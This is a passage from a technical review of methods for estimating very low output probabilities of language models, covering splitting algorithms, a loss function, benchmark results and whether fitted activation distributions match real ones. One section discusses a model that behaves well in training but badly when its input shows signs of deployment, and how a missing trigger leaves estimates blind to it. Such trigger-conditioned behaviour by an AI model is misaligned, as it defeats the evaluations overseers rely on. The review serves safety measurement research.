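Suppose we define nine increasingly strict events, the last of which is the failure. If the first has probability 0.1, and each later event has probability 0.1 given the one before it, the failure has probability 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹. A probability of 0.1 is easy to estimate from a thousand samples, so nine batches of a thousand can replace billions of ordinary samples.

The later batches are difficult to sample. About 100 of the 1,000 samples survive the first level. The algorithm copies the survivors until it has 1,000 again, then moves each copy by small random steps and rejects any step that falls back below the level. With a suitable rule for accepting the remaining steps, the copies end up following the original distribution, restricted to the region above the level. The algorithm usually sets each level as it goes, at the value that a tenth of the current samples exceed.

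Splitting dates from the 1950s. According to *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptative Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (2015), versions that set their levels automatically appeared in the 2000s under several names, including adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats these as two names for one method. Engineers mostly use the name subset simulation, which comes from Siu-Kui Au and James Beck's work on buildings and bridges in earthquakes.

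If the 1,000 samples at each level were independent, each factor would have a relative error of √(0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 9.5%, and the product of nine would have an error of about 28%. Copies of the same survivor stay correlated for a while, so real errors are larger. Zuev tested subset simulation by estimating the probability, 1.27 × 10⁻¹⁰, that a sum of 1,000 independent Gaussians exceeds a threshold. Over 100 runs of roughly 30,000 samples each, the average estimate was 1.18 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the estimates had a relative standard deviation of 74%. Independent samples at each level would have given about 17%. Plain sampling would still need some ten billion samples to reach the same accuracy as one of these runs.

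Zuev's sampler drew from the Gaussian that defined the problem, whereas GA-AMLS draws from a distribution fitted to activations and estimates a tail probability of that fitted distribution.

### How GA-AMLS works

For each model and input distribution, Parulekar and Liu run the model on 65,536 inputs, record the activations before the final LayerNorm, and whiten them. They model the 512 whitened coordinates as independent Student-t variables with five degrees of freedom. For each target token, the algorithm then proceeds as follows:

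1. Draw 2,000 of the real whitened activations, called particles, and score each by the target's logit minus the highest competing logit.
2. Set the next level at the 60th percentile of the scores, or at zero if the percentile is above zero. Multiply the running estimate by the fraction of particles that reach the level, normally 40%.
3. Resample the survivors until there are 2,000 particles again.
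4. Move every particle through 900 steps, rejecting any step that takes its score below the level.
5. Return to step 2, and stop once the level is zero, where the target token draws level with its strongest competitor.

If 40% of samples survive each level, it takes about 13 levels to reach a probability of 10⁻⁵ and about 23 to reach 10⁻⁹. Zuev gives 10% as a nearly optimal survival rate, but if samples were independent, 10% and 40% would give almost the same error for the same total number of samples.

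The steps use the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm. From a whitened activation u, it proposes

u′ = u + h∇log π(u) + √(2h) ξ,

where π is the fitted density, h is the step size and ξ is a standard Gaussian vector. It accepts a proposal that stays above the level with probability

min(1, π(u′)q(u | u′) / (π(u)q(u′ | u))),

where q(u′ | u) is the density of proposing u′ from u. This correction ensures that the particles follow π above the level, whatever the step size.

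The gradient in the method's name is therefore the gradient of the fitted density and doesn't point towards the target token. For a coordinate with value u, it equals −6u/(5 + u²), which pulls the coordinate back towards zero. At u = 5 the pull is −1, compared with −5 for a Gaussian. This pull keeps particles close to typical activations as the rising levels push them towards the failure region.

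During the first 126 steps at each level, the algorithm adjusts the step size h to accept about 57% of proposals, the theoretical optimum in high dimensions. It then keeps h fixed. In tuning experiments, a random walk without the gradient typically had about twice the loss, even with twice as many steps. Parulekar and Liu tuned the method on tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. Plain sampling can measure probabilities in this range, so a user could tune the method the same way.

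Two details of the published algorithm affect what it estimates. The particles start as real activations, so the first factor describes the induced distribution and the later ones describe the fitted distribution. The fitted distribution is also too wide. A Student-t variable with five degrees of freedom and scale 1 has variance 5/3, while whitened activations have variance 1, so the fitted distribution has heavier tails and a standard deviation about 29% larger in every direction.

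### A loss that accepts zeros

Parulekar and Liu wanted to score raw estimates, including zeros, without the fitted curve that Wu and Hilton had used. Their Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss for an estimate q of a true probability p is

B(p, q) = ∫ₚ^q (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt.

They multiply it by p^(α−2), so that a tenfold error counts about the same however rare the event is. The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when q = 0. The loss is a proper scoring rule, like the Itakura–Saito loss, which it equals when α = 2 and ε = 0.

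The parameter α determines how underestimates compare with overestimates. At α = 1.5 they count equally, and without the small effect of ε the weighted loss is

2√r + 2/√r − 4, with r = q/p.

That gives 3.0 for a tenfold error in either direction, 16.2 for a hundredfold error and 59 for a thousandfold error. At α = 2, a thousandfold underestimate gives 992, but a thousandfold overestimate gives only 5.9. An optional further weight of p^(−γ) makes the rarest tokens count for more.

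### The ranking depends on the penalty

The table gives average losses over the benchmark's eight distributions.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 17.3 | 50.8 | 27.6 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| QLD | 67.3 | 53.7 | 47.0 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
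| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates count equally, GA-AMLS does clearly better than the other methods on the 1- and 4-layer models and about as well as QLD on the 2-layer model. The 2-layer result is close because of the hex distribution, where GA-AMLS has a loss of 273 and QLD has a loss of 66. Over the other seven distributions, GA-AMLS averages 19.1 and QLD averages 51.9. Across all three models, GA-AMLS has the lowest loss of the four methods in 19 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution.

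Even the best of these results is inaccurate in absolute terms. An estimator would have a loss of 17.3 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. The averages also depend heavily on the worst tokens, since one estimate wrong by a factor of 10,000 adds as much to the average as 66 estimates wrong by a factor of ten.

At α = 2, QLD has a lower loss than GA-AMLS in all 24 combinations. QLD usually overestimates, which this loss function barely penalizes. For example, its loss of 5.3 on the colon distribution and the 1-layer model equals the loss from overestimating every probability by a factor of about 550. GA-AMLS's estimates are centred closer to the truth, but a few are far too low and determine its average loss.

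Parulekar and Liu conclude that the choice of estimator should depend on how harmful each kind of error is, and that someone auditing for catastrophic risks may prefer overestimates. That is reasonable, but QLD overestimates as a side effect of how it recombines activations, and it isn't guaranteed to overestimate for any particular token. Its loss on hex at α = 2 is 14,600 on the 2-layer model, which is only possible if it badly underestimates some tokens. A user who wanted a safety margin could also multiply GA-AMLS's estimates by a constant, though the constant would have to be large to cover its worst underestimates.

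### Why the text-based methods fell to last place

MHIS and ITGIS led Wu and Hilton's 2024 ranking, but here they have by far the highest losses. For the rarest tokens, they often find no sequence that produces the target, so they return zero. This can happen even if their estimates are correct on average. If a search succeeds in one run out of 100, the successful run has to return 100 times the true probability for the average to be correct.

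Wu and Hilton's fitted curve hid this problem by turning every zero into a positive number. After the fit, MHIS scored slightly better than QLD on the 1-layer model (1.55 against 1.70). The raw losses at α = 2, where the SPB loss is almost the Itakura–Saito loss, are 312,000 for MHIS and 7.9 for QLD. After correction against known answers, the text-based methods distinguish more common tokens from rarer ones better than QLD does, but their uncorrected estimates are often useless.

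The size of the gap depends on ε, though. A zero is penalized about as much as an estimate equal to ε, which is 3.5 × 10⁻¹² for the α = 1.5 results. The penalty for a zero is therefore about 30 for a token with probability 10⁻⁹ but about 3,400 for one with probability 10⁻⁵. A sensible user wouldn't take a zero literally, and could replace it with 10⁻⁹, the bottom of the range of interest, without knowing the true probabilities. This would cut the penalty for a token with probability 10⁻⁷ from about 330 to 16.

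Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. The text-based methods' losses fell steeply as ε grew, and their ranking against the other methods changed at the largest values. GA-AMLS had the lowest loss at α = 1.5 on the 1- and 4-layer models across the whole range, so its lead there depends less on the choice of ε than the text-based methods' low ranking does.

### Rare tokens and noisy references

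The relative standard error of the benchmark's reference probabilities falls as tokens become more common, from about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹ to 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 5% at 10⁻⁷. Parulekar and Liu therefore repeated the comparison without the tokens that appeared least often in the 2³² reference samples, and broke the results down by how often each token appeared. The next table combines their count bands into three. It uses α = 1.5, and each cell gives QLD's loss followed by GA-AMLS's.

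| Appearances in 2³² samples | Reference probability | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 49 | below 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 124.7 / 18.3 | 96.1 / 18.1 | 86.6 / 17.7 |
| 50 to 1,999 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 50.0 / 18.8 | 41.9 / 25.3 | 38.3 / 16.9 |
| 2,000 or more | above 4.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 14.4 / 13.3 | 14.9 / 89.2 | 9.9 / 30.7 |

QLD improves steadily as tokens become more common, and for the most common group it beats GA-AMLS on the two larger models. Among tokens that appeared at least 50 times, QLD has the lower average loss on the 2-layer model (31.1 against 50.8). GA-AMLS still has the lower loss on the other two models, but only narrowly on the 4-layer model (22.6 against 26.6). The overall ranking therefore depends on how many very rare tokens the benchmark includes.

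Noise in the references can't explain GA-AMLS's lead on the rarest tokens. If the reference were off by a factor of 1.5, a perfect estimate would have a loss below 0.1, whereas the observed losses are 18 and 125. GA-AMLS also does better on all three models in the middle row, where the references have a standard error of at most 14%. But the references are too noisy to read much into the result for any single token near 10⁻⁹.

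### Errors that repeat from run to run

Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs of GA-AMLS and QLD suggest that averaging several runs would not improve GA-AMLS, even though it involves a great deal of random sampling. Most of the 264 targets were a balanced selection across rarities, but 24 were tokens that GA-AMLS had underestimated especially badly.

GA-AMLS estimates for a single token can vary little between runs and still be wrong by orders of magnitude. Within each combination of model and distribution, the median standard deviation between runs was at most 0.10 in the base-10 logarithm, or about 26%. Errors varied more across tokens than QLD's did, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 in the same units, or factors of 5 to about 1,300. Differences between runs made up at most 1.2% of the total variance, so averaging runs would hardly help.

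Some of the spreads between runs are suspiciously small. With 2,000 independent particles at each level, the relative error should be 10% to 13%, or about 0.04 to 0.06 in the base-10 logarithm, but the lowest reported median spread rounds to 0.00. The runs in that setting may have shared some randomness.

Poor mixing could also cause consistent errors. If 900 steps were too few for the particles to spread out above each level, the estimates would depend on which particles happened to survive earlier levels. Parulekar and Liu found acceptance rates close to the intended 57%, including in runs that badly underestimated the probability. In representative runs, a particle's score became nearly independent of its earlier values after roughly 9 to 13 steps, so 900 steps should be more than enough for the score to mix.

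These checks make poor mixing an unlikely explanation but don't rule it out. The score is a single number, and some of the particle's 512 coordinates could change more slowly than it does. The checks also can't reveal a part of the failure region that no particle reached. Parulekar and Liu attribute the worst underestimates mainly to the fitted distribution's tails, and acknowledge that some particles may be activations that no text produces.

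### Cost

Once the activations are stored, GA-AMLS takes six to nine minutes per target token, roughly 300 to 400 times as long as QLD. It is about three to seven times slower than the text-based methods. Estimating 256 tokens one after another would take more than a day for each model and distribution.

GA-AMLS is a poor use of computation on models this small. Based on the operation counts that Parulekar and Liu report for the 2-layer model, running GA-AMLS on 256 tokens takes nearly half as much arithmetic as running the model on all 2³² inputs, which gives reference values for every token at once. GA-AMLS would compare much better on a large model, because the computation needed for brute force grows with the whole network, while the computation for a GA-AMLS step depends only on the width of the final activation and the vocabulary size. The short autocorrelation times also suggest that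 fewer than 900 steps might be enough.

### Splitting without a fitted distribution

Multilevel splitting doesn't itself require a fitted activation distribution. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to prompts generated from a Gaussian vector z. For each position in the prompt, a fixed linear map turns z into a point in the embedding space of a second language model, and the token with the nearest embedding fills that position. The model under test then responds to the prompt, and the score measures how long or repetitive the response is.

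Here the Gaussian is exact because it defines the distribution of prompts. The score is flat wherever small changes in z leave the prompt the same. A search that needs gradients would fail there, but subset simulation only compares scores. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The drawback is that the prompts follow an artificial distribution that depends on the second model. Eshra and colleagues describe their results as controlled reference measures, not as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

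Activations can also guide the splitting while the method still samples text. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, study a model's random responses to a fixed prompt. They generate many responses in parallel, pause at intervals, and use scores or the model's activations to sort the unfinished responses into groups. Each group then gets about the same number of continuations, however small its probability, so promising but unlikely beginnings are continued more often than in ordinary sampling.

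Weights keep the estimate unbiased. Suppose a group of beginnings has total weight W and the algorithm generates n continuations from it. For each continuation, it picks a beginning with probability w/W, where w is that beginning's weight, and gives the continuation a weight of W/n. The continuations of a beginning with weight w therefore have an expected total weight of n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w. The final estimate is the total weight of the responses in which the rare event occurs. If the activations predict the event poorly, the estimate becomes noisier but stays unbiased, whereas a poor fit in GA-AMLS biases the estimate.

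The benchmark is a different problem because its inputs are random and the model's output for each input is deterministic. But the input tokens are independent, so one could build the inputs token by token and split the promising beginnings in the same way. This would save samples only if the activations partway through an input helped predict the token the model outputs at the end.

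## When does a probability computed over activations equal the true one?

QLD and GA-AMLS both estimate the probability of the failure region under a distribution used in place of the real one. More computation reduces the error in that estimate, but not the difference between the probability under the substitute distribution and the true probability.

### An exact identity

Let P be the induced activation distribution and F the failure region, so that the activation f(x) lies in F exactly when the model outputs the target token on input x. Then

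p = Pr[f(x) ∈ F] = P(F), with x drawn from D.

The identity holds for any model, any input distribution and any cut after which the activation determines the logits. The activations don't need to be Gaussian. If several texts share an activation, P assigns it the sum of their probabilities, so moving from text to activations doesn't change the probability being computed.

The estimators replace P by a fitted distribution Q, and so they estimate q = Q(F). Their error splits into two terms:

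log(estimate/p) = log(estimate/q) + log(q/p).

The first term comes from having too few samples or particles, and the second from the mismatch between the two distributions. More computation reduces only the first. Parulekar and Liu draw the same distinction and add that agreement between p and q depends mostly on how well the fit matches the joint tails of the activations.

The two probabilities are thus equal when Q(F) = P(F), so Q has to match P on only one number per target token. Errors in how Q distributes probability outside F don't affect the result. Errors inside F don't either if they cancel, with too much probability in one part and too little in another, but one can't rely on that happening.

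### Finitely many points

Inputs of a fixed length drawn from a finite vocabulary can take only finitely many values, and each gives one activation, so P is concentrated on a finite set of points. A continuous distribution Q, such as a Gaussian, gives that set probability zero. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event, so the distance between P and Q is 1, however well Q is fitted. In general, |P(F) − Q(F)| is at most this distance, but a bound of 1 is useless because no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

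Two distributions can have a total variation distance of 1 and still give nearly equal probabilities to the events that matter here. Take a million equally likely points, evenly spaced between 0 and 1. Their total variation distance from the uniform distribution is 1, yet the two distributions give any interval the same probability to within about one in a million. The distance is 1 because the set of those million points has probability 1 under the first distribution and 0 under the second. Failure regions are unlike that set, since F is a convex region with flat sides after the final LayerNorm.

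There are also very many points. If each of 20 positions could hold any of 1,000 equally likely tokens, there would be 10⁶⁰ texts, and an event of probability 10⁻⁹ would contain 10⁵¹ of them. A smooth density can describe so many points well if it puts the right amount of probability in each region.

### Small absolute errors

Like Diaconis and Freedman's result on projections, the usual guarantee behind the central limit theorem limits only the absolute error. The Berry–Esseen theorem makes that guarantee precise. For a standardised sum of n independent, identically distributed terms, it says that the cumulative distribution function is nowhere farther from the Gaussian one than

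Cρ/√n,

where C is a constant a little under one half and ρ is the average cubed size of a standardised term, which is at least 1. Each residual-stream coordinate in Zhou and Bordelon's network receives a weighted sum of 3,072 MLP values. Even if those values were independent and equally weighted, the theorem could only promise an error below about 0.8%, which says almost nothing about an event with a Gaussian probability of 10⁻⁹. Bringing the bound itself down to 10⁻⁹ would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ terms.

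The actual error in the tail can be large too. The standardised sum of 512 independent exponential variables has a cumulative distribution function within 0.6 percentage points of the Gaussian one everywhere, so a histogram of it would look normal. But the sum lies more than six standard deviations above its mean with probability 1.4 × 10⁻⁸, about 14 times the Gaussian value, and the probability that it lies more than six below is about a fiftieth of the Gaussian value. A Gaussian fitted to the centre of this distribution would therefore underestimate the upper-tail probability and overestimate the lower-tail one.

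A rare-event estimate requires a limit on the ratio of P(F) to Q(F). One version of the central limit theorem controls this ratio when the terms have light enough tails, but only at thresholds well below n^(1/6) standard deviations. For n = 512, n^(1/6) is 2.8, and the benchmark's target tokens correspond to thresholds between 4.3 and 6.

### Triggers missing from the sample

Suppose a pattern occurs in one text in a million, and the model outputs the target token exactly when the pattern is present. The pattern could be two particular tokens at two particular positions, each with probability 1/1,000. The true probability of outputting the target token is then 10⁻⁶.

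Both activation-based estimators work from 65,536 stored activations. The chance that at least one of them comes from a text with the pattern is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^65,536 ≈ 6%.

In the other 94% of cases, a second model that ignores the pattern but is otherwise identical would have produced exactly the same stored activations. It also has the same unembedding matrix, so an estimator that uses only the activations and this matrix must return the same answer for both models, although the true probability is 10⁻⁶ for the first and zero for the second. Changing the fitted distribution does not help, because the models differ only in the layers before the cut, which the estimator uses only to produce its sample. If the second model's probability were 10⁻⁹ instead of zero, the single answer with the smallest worst-case error factor would be about 3 × 10⁻⁸, which is wrong by a factor of 32 for both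 models.

If none of 65,536 random inputs produces the target token, the data alone support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that its probability is below 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. Any more precise estimate depends on the assumed shape of the tail.

Even a sample that contains the trigger may not help. GA-AMLS takes only the mean and covariance from the stored activations, and fixes the shape of the tails in advance. If the trigger's activation lay 30 units from the mean in some whitened direction, that one point would raise the variance in that direction by about 1.4%, which hardly moves the fitted tail. The algorithm also starts its particles from only 2,000 of the stored activations, which would include a text with the trigger in about one run in 500. One would need three million inputs for a 95% chance of including a text with the trigger at all, and counting failures among them would already reveal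 the pattern.

This case is extreme because every failure comes from one pattern that leaves no trace in other inputs. A token might instead get the highest logit through thousands of different combinations of ordinary tokens, each of which adds a little to its logit. The sample would then contain partial versions of those combinations, and the tail would continue a trend already visible in the data, so extrapolation would have a reasonable chance of working. Nobody has sorted the benchmark's target tokens into these two kinds.

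The extreme case is close to one that motivates the research. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that behaves well in training and badly once its input shows signs of real deployment. Such a sign would be a trigger in the sense above. Wu and Hilton suggest choosing an input distribution broad enough to give every possible deployment input a nonzero probability, and then estimating how often the model does something catastrophic. They also suggest training a model to lower the estimated probability of a bad output. If the stored activations don't include the trigger, the estimate carries no information about it, and training could push the estimate close to zero without changing the bad behaviour.

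### Probability where no input lands

The opposite error is just as easy to make. A Gaussian or Student-t distribution has positive density everywhere, so it gives positive probability to every token that wins in some open region of activation space, even if no text from D can elicit that token.

The regions where different tokens win divide up activation space, so the fitted probabilities of all 48,262 tokens must add up to 1, as the true ones do, but this hardly constrains the estimates for rare tokens. If 40,000 tokens never won on any input, and the fit gave each of them a probability of 10⁻⁸, the misplaced probability would total 0.04%, and the estimates for common tokens would look fine.

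The benchmark can't reveal this kind of error, because Wu and Hilton score only tokens whose measured frequency lies between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Many other tokens presumably have much lower probabilities or are never the model's top output, and an estimator could assign 10⁻⁶ to thousands of them without affecting its score. A developer would start with a token that would be alarming if it appeared, and would want to know whether to trust an estimate of 10⁻⁶ for it. The published results can't show this, because they don't include tokens whose true probability is close to zero.

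### Evidence on the choice of fitted distribution

Parulekar and Liu tested how much the choice of fitted distribution matters by running GA-AMLS with a Gaussian and with several Student-t distributions, which have heavier tails the fewer degrees of freedom they have. They used 12 target tokens from each of three input distributions (hex, colon and english) on the 2-layer model, with one run per token, and counted the estimates that were at least a thousand times too low. On hex, the hardest of the three, the share of such estimates was about 0% for a Student-t with 3 degrees of freedom, 8% with 5, 50% with 10, and 92% for the Gaussian. The choice made much less difference on colon and english.

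With 12 tokens, 8% is a single token. The measure counts one token for the fit with 5 degrees of freedom and eleven for the Gaussian, a difference far too large to be luck. It counts none for the fit with 3 degrees of freedom, but a difference of one token shows very little. The measure also counts only underestimates. Heavier tails tend to raise every estimate, so a fit that made all of them far too high would score a perfect 0%. The results show that a Gaussian is badly wrong for hex, but not that 3 degrees of freedom is more accurate than 5. Parulekar and Liu describe 5 as a tuned compromise.

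Their tuning experiments also support this. On tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, Gaussian fits had a median loss 5.12 times that of otherwise identical Student-t fits, and the Student-t did better across the input distributions and model sizes used for tuning. These experiments tested the fit in a much less extreme part of the tail than the method is meant for.

### One shared scale or 512 separate ones

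The default fit treats the 512 whitened coordinates as independent. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that GA-AMLS therefore keeps QLD's independence assumption, but makes it explicit and replaceable. They replaced it with a multivariate Student-t distribution, in which extreme values tend to occur in many coordinates at once. With 5 degrees of freedom in both versions, the share of hex estimates that were at least a thousand times too low fell from 8% to 0%.

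To see why this could matter, it helps to build the two distributions from Gaussian variables. A Student-t variable with ν degrees of freedom is a standard Gaussian z multiplied by a random scale √(ν/W), where W has a chi-squared distribution with ν degrees of freedom. When W happens to be small, the result is large. The two versions are

- independent: uᵢ = zᵢ√(ν/Wᵢ), with a separate Wᵢ for each coordinate
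- shared: uᵢ = zᵢ√(ν/W), with one W for the whole vector.

Failure depends on the activation's component along the direction of the design point, α·u. With a shared scale, this component is a Gaussian times the common factor, so it has the same heavy-tailed Student-t distribution in every direction. With separate scales, a direction that draws on all 512 coordinates averages over their unrelated factors. An unusually large value in one coordinate adds only about a twentieth of its size to the component, which therefore stays close to Gaussian until very far into the tail.

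The difference is large at the relevant distance. The table uses 5 degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, as in the published algorithm.

| Fitted distribution | Probability that α·u exceeds 6 |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Independent Student-t, α spread evenly over 512 coordinates | about 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Independent Student-t, α along one coordinate | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Shared-scale Student-t, any α | 9.2 × 10⁻⁴ |

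A shared scale thus raises the probability several hundredfold in an evenly spread direction, enough to largely correct many estimates that would otherwise be a thousand times too low. The experiment is weak evidence, because the fall from 8% to 0% again comes from one token.

Another problem with the independent version is that its answer depends on the choice of coordinate axes. The middle rows of the table are for the same distribution and differ only in how α lies relative to those axes. Whitening determines the axes only up to a rotation, and the choice of rotation has no meaning in the original problem. Two people could use the same activations and degrees of freedom, but factorise the covariance matrix differently and get answers that differ by a factor of several hundred. The Gaussian and the shared-scale Student-t don't have this problem because they are unchanged by any rotation.

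The two versions also predict different distributions of vector length. Under the independent fit, nearly all vectors have a length close to 29. Under the shared-scale fit, the middle 90% of lengths run from about 15 to 47, and one vector in a hundred is longer than 68. Whitening gives the real activations a root-mean-square length of 22.6 but doesn't determine their spread around it. That spread could be wide, because nothing forces activations to a common length before the final LayerNorm. A histogram of the 65,536 lengths already stored would show which fit is closer.

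### Heavier tails or just more width?

With a scale of 1, as in Parulekar and Liu's pseudocode, the Student-t fit has both heavier tails and a larger variance than the Gaussian fit. Its variance is ν/(ν − 2), which exceeds the whitened activations' variance of 1 and grows as the degrees of freedom, ν, fall.

The last column of the next table shows the effect of width alone, without heavy tails. It gives the probability that a wider Gaussian exceeds the threshold that a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 exceeds with probability 10⁻⁹.

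| Fit | Hex estimates at least 1,000 times too low | Standard deviation of each coordinate | Probability for a Gaussian of that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% | 1.73 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Student-t, 5 degrees of freedom | 8% | 1.29 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Student-t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% | 1.12 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gaussian | 92% | 1.00 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |

Width alone would put the four fits in the order the experiment found. Raising the standard deviation from 1 to 1.29 multiplies the probability by 1,700, more than the factor of 1,000 that defines a failed estimate here. Rescaling the Student-t with 5 degrees of freedom to variance 1, so that only its tails differed from the Gaussian's, would give a probability of roughly 5 × 10⁻⁸ in an evenly spread direction, about 50 times the Gaussian value. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, much of the apparent benefit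 of heavy tails may therefore come from width.

The tuning result has the same ambiguity, but it does show that the Gaussian with the correct variance underestimated the probabilities of many tokens between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³. If whitened activations were Gaussian, a distribution 1.29 times too wide would overestimate a probability of 10⁻³ by a factor of about 8 and one of 10⁻⁵ by a factor of about 48. Yet the wider fit scored better on tokens in that range.

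Two more fits, a Gaussian with variance 5/3 and a Student-t with variance 1, would separate the explanations. If the wide Gaussian did as well as the default, the width would be acting as a correction factor, because the true variance is 1. That factor grows from 8 at a probability of 10⁻³ to 1,700 at 10⁻⁹, and there would be no reason to expect a width tuned on common tokens to work for rare ones or for another model. The comparison between separate and shared scales avoids this problem as long as both versions have a scale of 1, because both then have variance 5/3 in every direction.

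### The same problem in engineering

Engineers also calculate the probability of extreme events from distributions fitted to ordinary ones, and have argued for decades about what the results mean. *Probabilistic Modelling as Decision Making* (Grigoriu, Veneziano and Cornell, 1979) lists the arbitrary choice of distribution among the obstacles to using probabilistic reliability in design. It describes the problem as most severe when a design has to be very reliable and data are scarce, as they are for the tails of loads and strengths.

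People usually pick a family of distributions, such as the Gaussian, and set its mean and covariance from data. *A Non-Probabilistic Concept of Reliability* (Ben-Haim, 1994) points out that these quantities depend on typical events, so the tail probabilities can be far too high or too low if the family is only approximately right. The fit in GA-AMLS is a clear example.

Ben-Haim illustrates the danger with a tube that bursts when its internal pressure gets too high. The designer models the pressure as exponential with mean 1 and chooses a wall thickness that gives a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. The true density has a slight bump beyond a pressure of 4, which changes the mean by about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Ben-Haim calculates that the true failure probability is ten times the design value.

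The calculation wrongly counts the whole bump as failure. That would be correct only if the tube burst at a pressure of 4 or less, but a tube designed for a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ withstands pressures up to 13.8, where the bump is almost zero. The argument still holds if the bump is moved to start at 13.8. A bump of the same shape there, containing a probability of 9 × 10⁻⁶, raises the failure probability tenfold but changes the mean by only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. An average of fewer than about 70 million measured pressures would have a random error larger than that change.

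The textbook *Structural Reliability Methods* (Ditlevsen and Madsen, 2005) concludes that a computed reliability depends on both the structure and how much the engineer knows, so it changes when the engineer learns more. Ideally, all models that fit the same information would give about the same failure probability, but the book says this is harder to achieve for smaller probabilities. It therefore proposes making every comparison within one standard model, much as laboratories compare the strength of materials only through standardised tests. Engineering practice has also moved towards standardisation. *Reliability*, part of a model code by the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), says that engineers should calculate failure probabilities from standardised types of distribution and must test any other type on representative data.

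Failure probabilities computed with the same standard model can be compared even when they are inaccurate. A bridge with a computed failure probability of 10⁻⁶ is probably safer than one with 10⁻⁴, even if neither number matches the frequency of collapse. This works because bridges share the same kinds of load and material, and because writers of design codes can adjust the required level from experience. Activation-based estimates are harder to compare because their errors differ by large factors from token to token. Even if the same standard fit is used for every token, the resulting ranking could be badly wrong.

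Under the JCSS engineering rules, a reliability index computed by an approximate method should not exceed the correct one by more than 5% of the target level. For a target probability of 10⁻⁶, that allows a probability estimate about 3.3 times too low. An estimate a thousand times too low would put the index at 6.0 instead of 4.75, which is 26% too high.

Tail probabilities are easier to check for a language model than for a structure. Engineers cannot observe a billion winters to find out how often a snow load exceeds some limit, but for a language model D and the network are both known exactly, so the uncertainty about the tail comes only from replacing P. One can run the model on a few million inputs and compare the fitted probabilities with the real frequencies of tokens near 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. For that part of the tail, this would meet the requirement to test an unusual distribution on representative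 data. Using the same comparison to correct an estimate of 10⁻⁹ would require assuming that the mismatch keeps growing at the same rate over another four orders of magnitude, which would be false if a trigger first appeared at 10⁻⁶.

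## Does an activation that fails correspond to any real input?

GA-AMLS finishes with 2,000 artificial activations in the failure region, without checking whether any text produces them. Recent theorems imply that almost no such activation can be produced by text. This is less damaging to the estimate than it sounds, because the estimate doesn't depend on any particular artificial activation having a text that produces it.

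### Different texts give different activations

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the map from a text to its last token's activation is injective with probability one. They assume that:

- the model is a decoder-only transformer, in which each position sees only itself and earlier positions, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum input length
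- every component is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around each point (the GELU nonlinearity qualifies, but ReLU, which has a kink, does not)
- the initial weights come from a distribution with a density
- training consists of finitely many gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

The proof takes two different texts and treats the squared distance between their activations as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights for which the two activations differ, so the function isn't zero everywhere, and the activations coincide with probability zero when the weights are initialized at random. There are only finitely many pairs of texts, so the same holds for all pairs at once. Training doesn't change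 this, because a gradient step almost never maps a region of weights with positive volume to a set of zero volume.

The benchmark's models use GELU, so they fit the premise about components. von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, extends the argument to every layer and to smooth optimisers such as Adam, but not to gradient clipping or low-precision training. Real computers also round every number, so exact injectivity is an idealisation. Even so, Nikolaou and colleagues compared about five billion pairs of prompts and found no two prompts with the same activation. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between activations was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. von Strauss found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using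 Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem to the model's output probabilities, with the same caveat about rounding.

Injectivity makes it possible to recover a text from its activations. SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, does this from left to right. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries tokens until one reproduces it. It keeps that token and repeats the search at each later position. For a 33-token benchmark input this takes at most 33 × 48,262 ≈ 1.6 million trials, and using gradients to order the candidates usually takes far fewer. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, SipIt recovered every token from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds per prompt on average.

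SipIt can't check the output of GA-AMLS, though, because SipIt needs the activations at every position and GA-AMLS samples only the one at the last position. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that the last activation identifies the text in principle, but they leave finding an efficient way to recover the text to future work.

### Most activations have no text behind them

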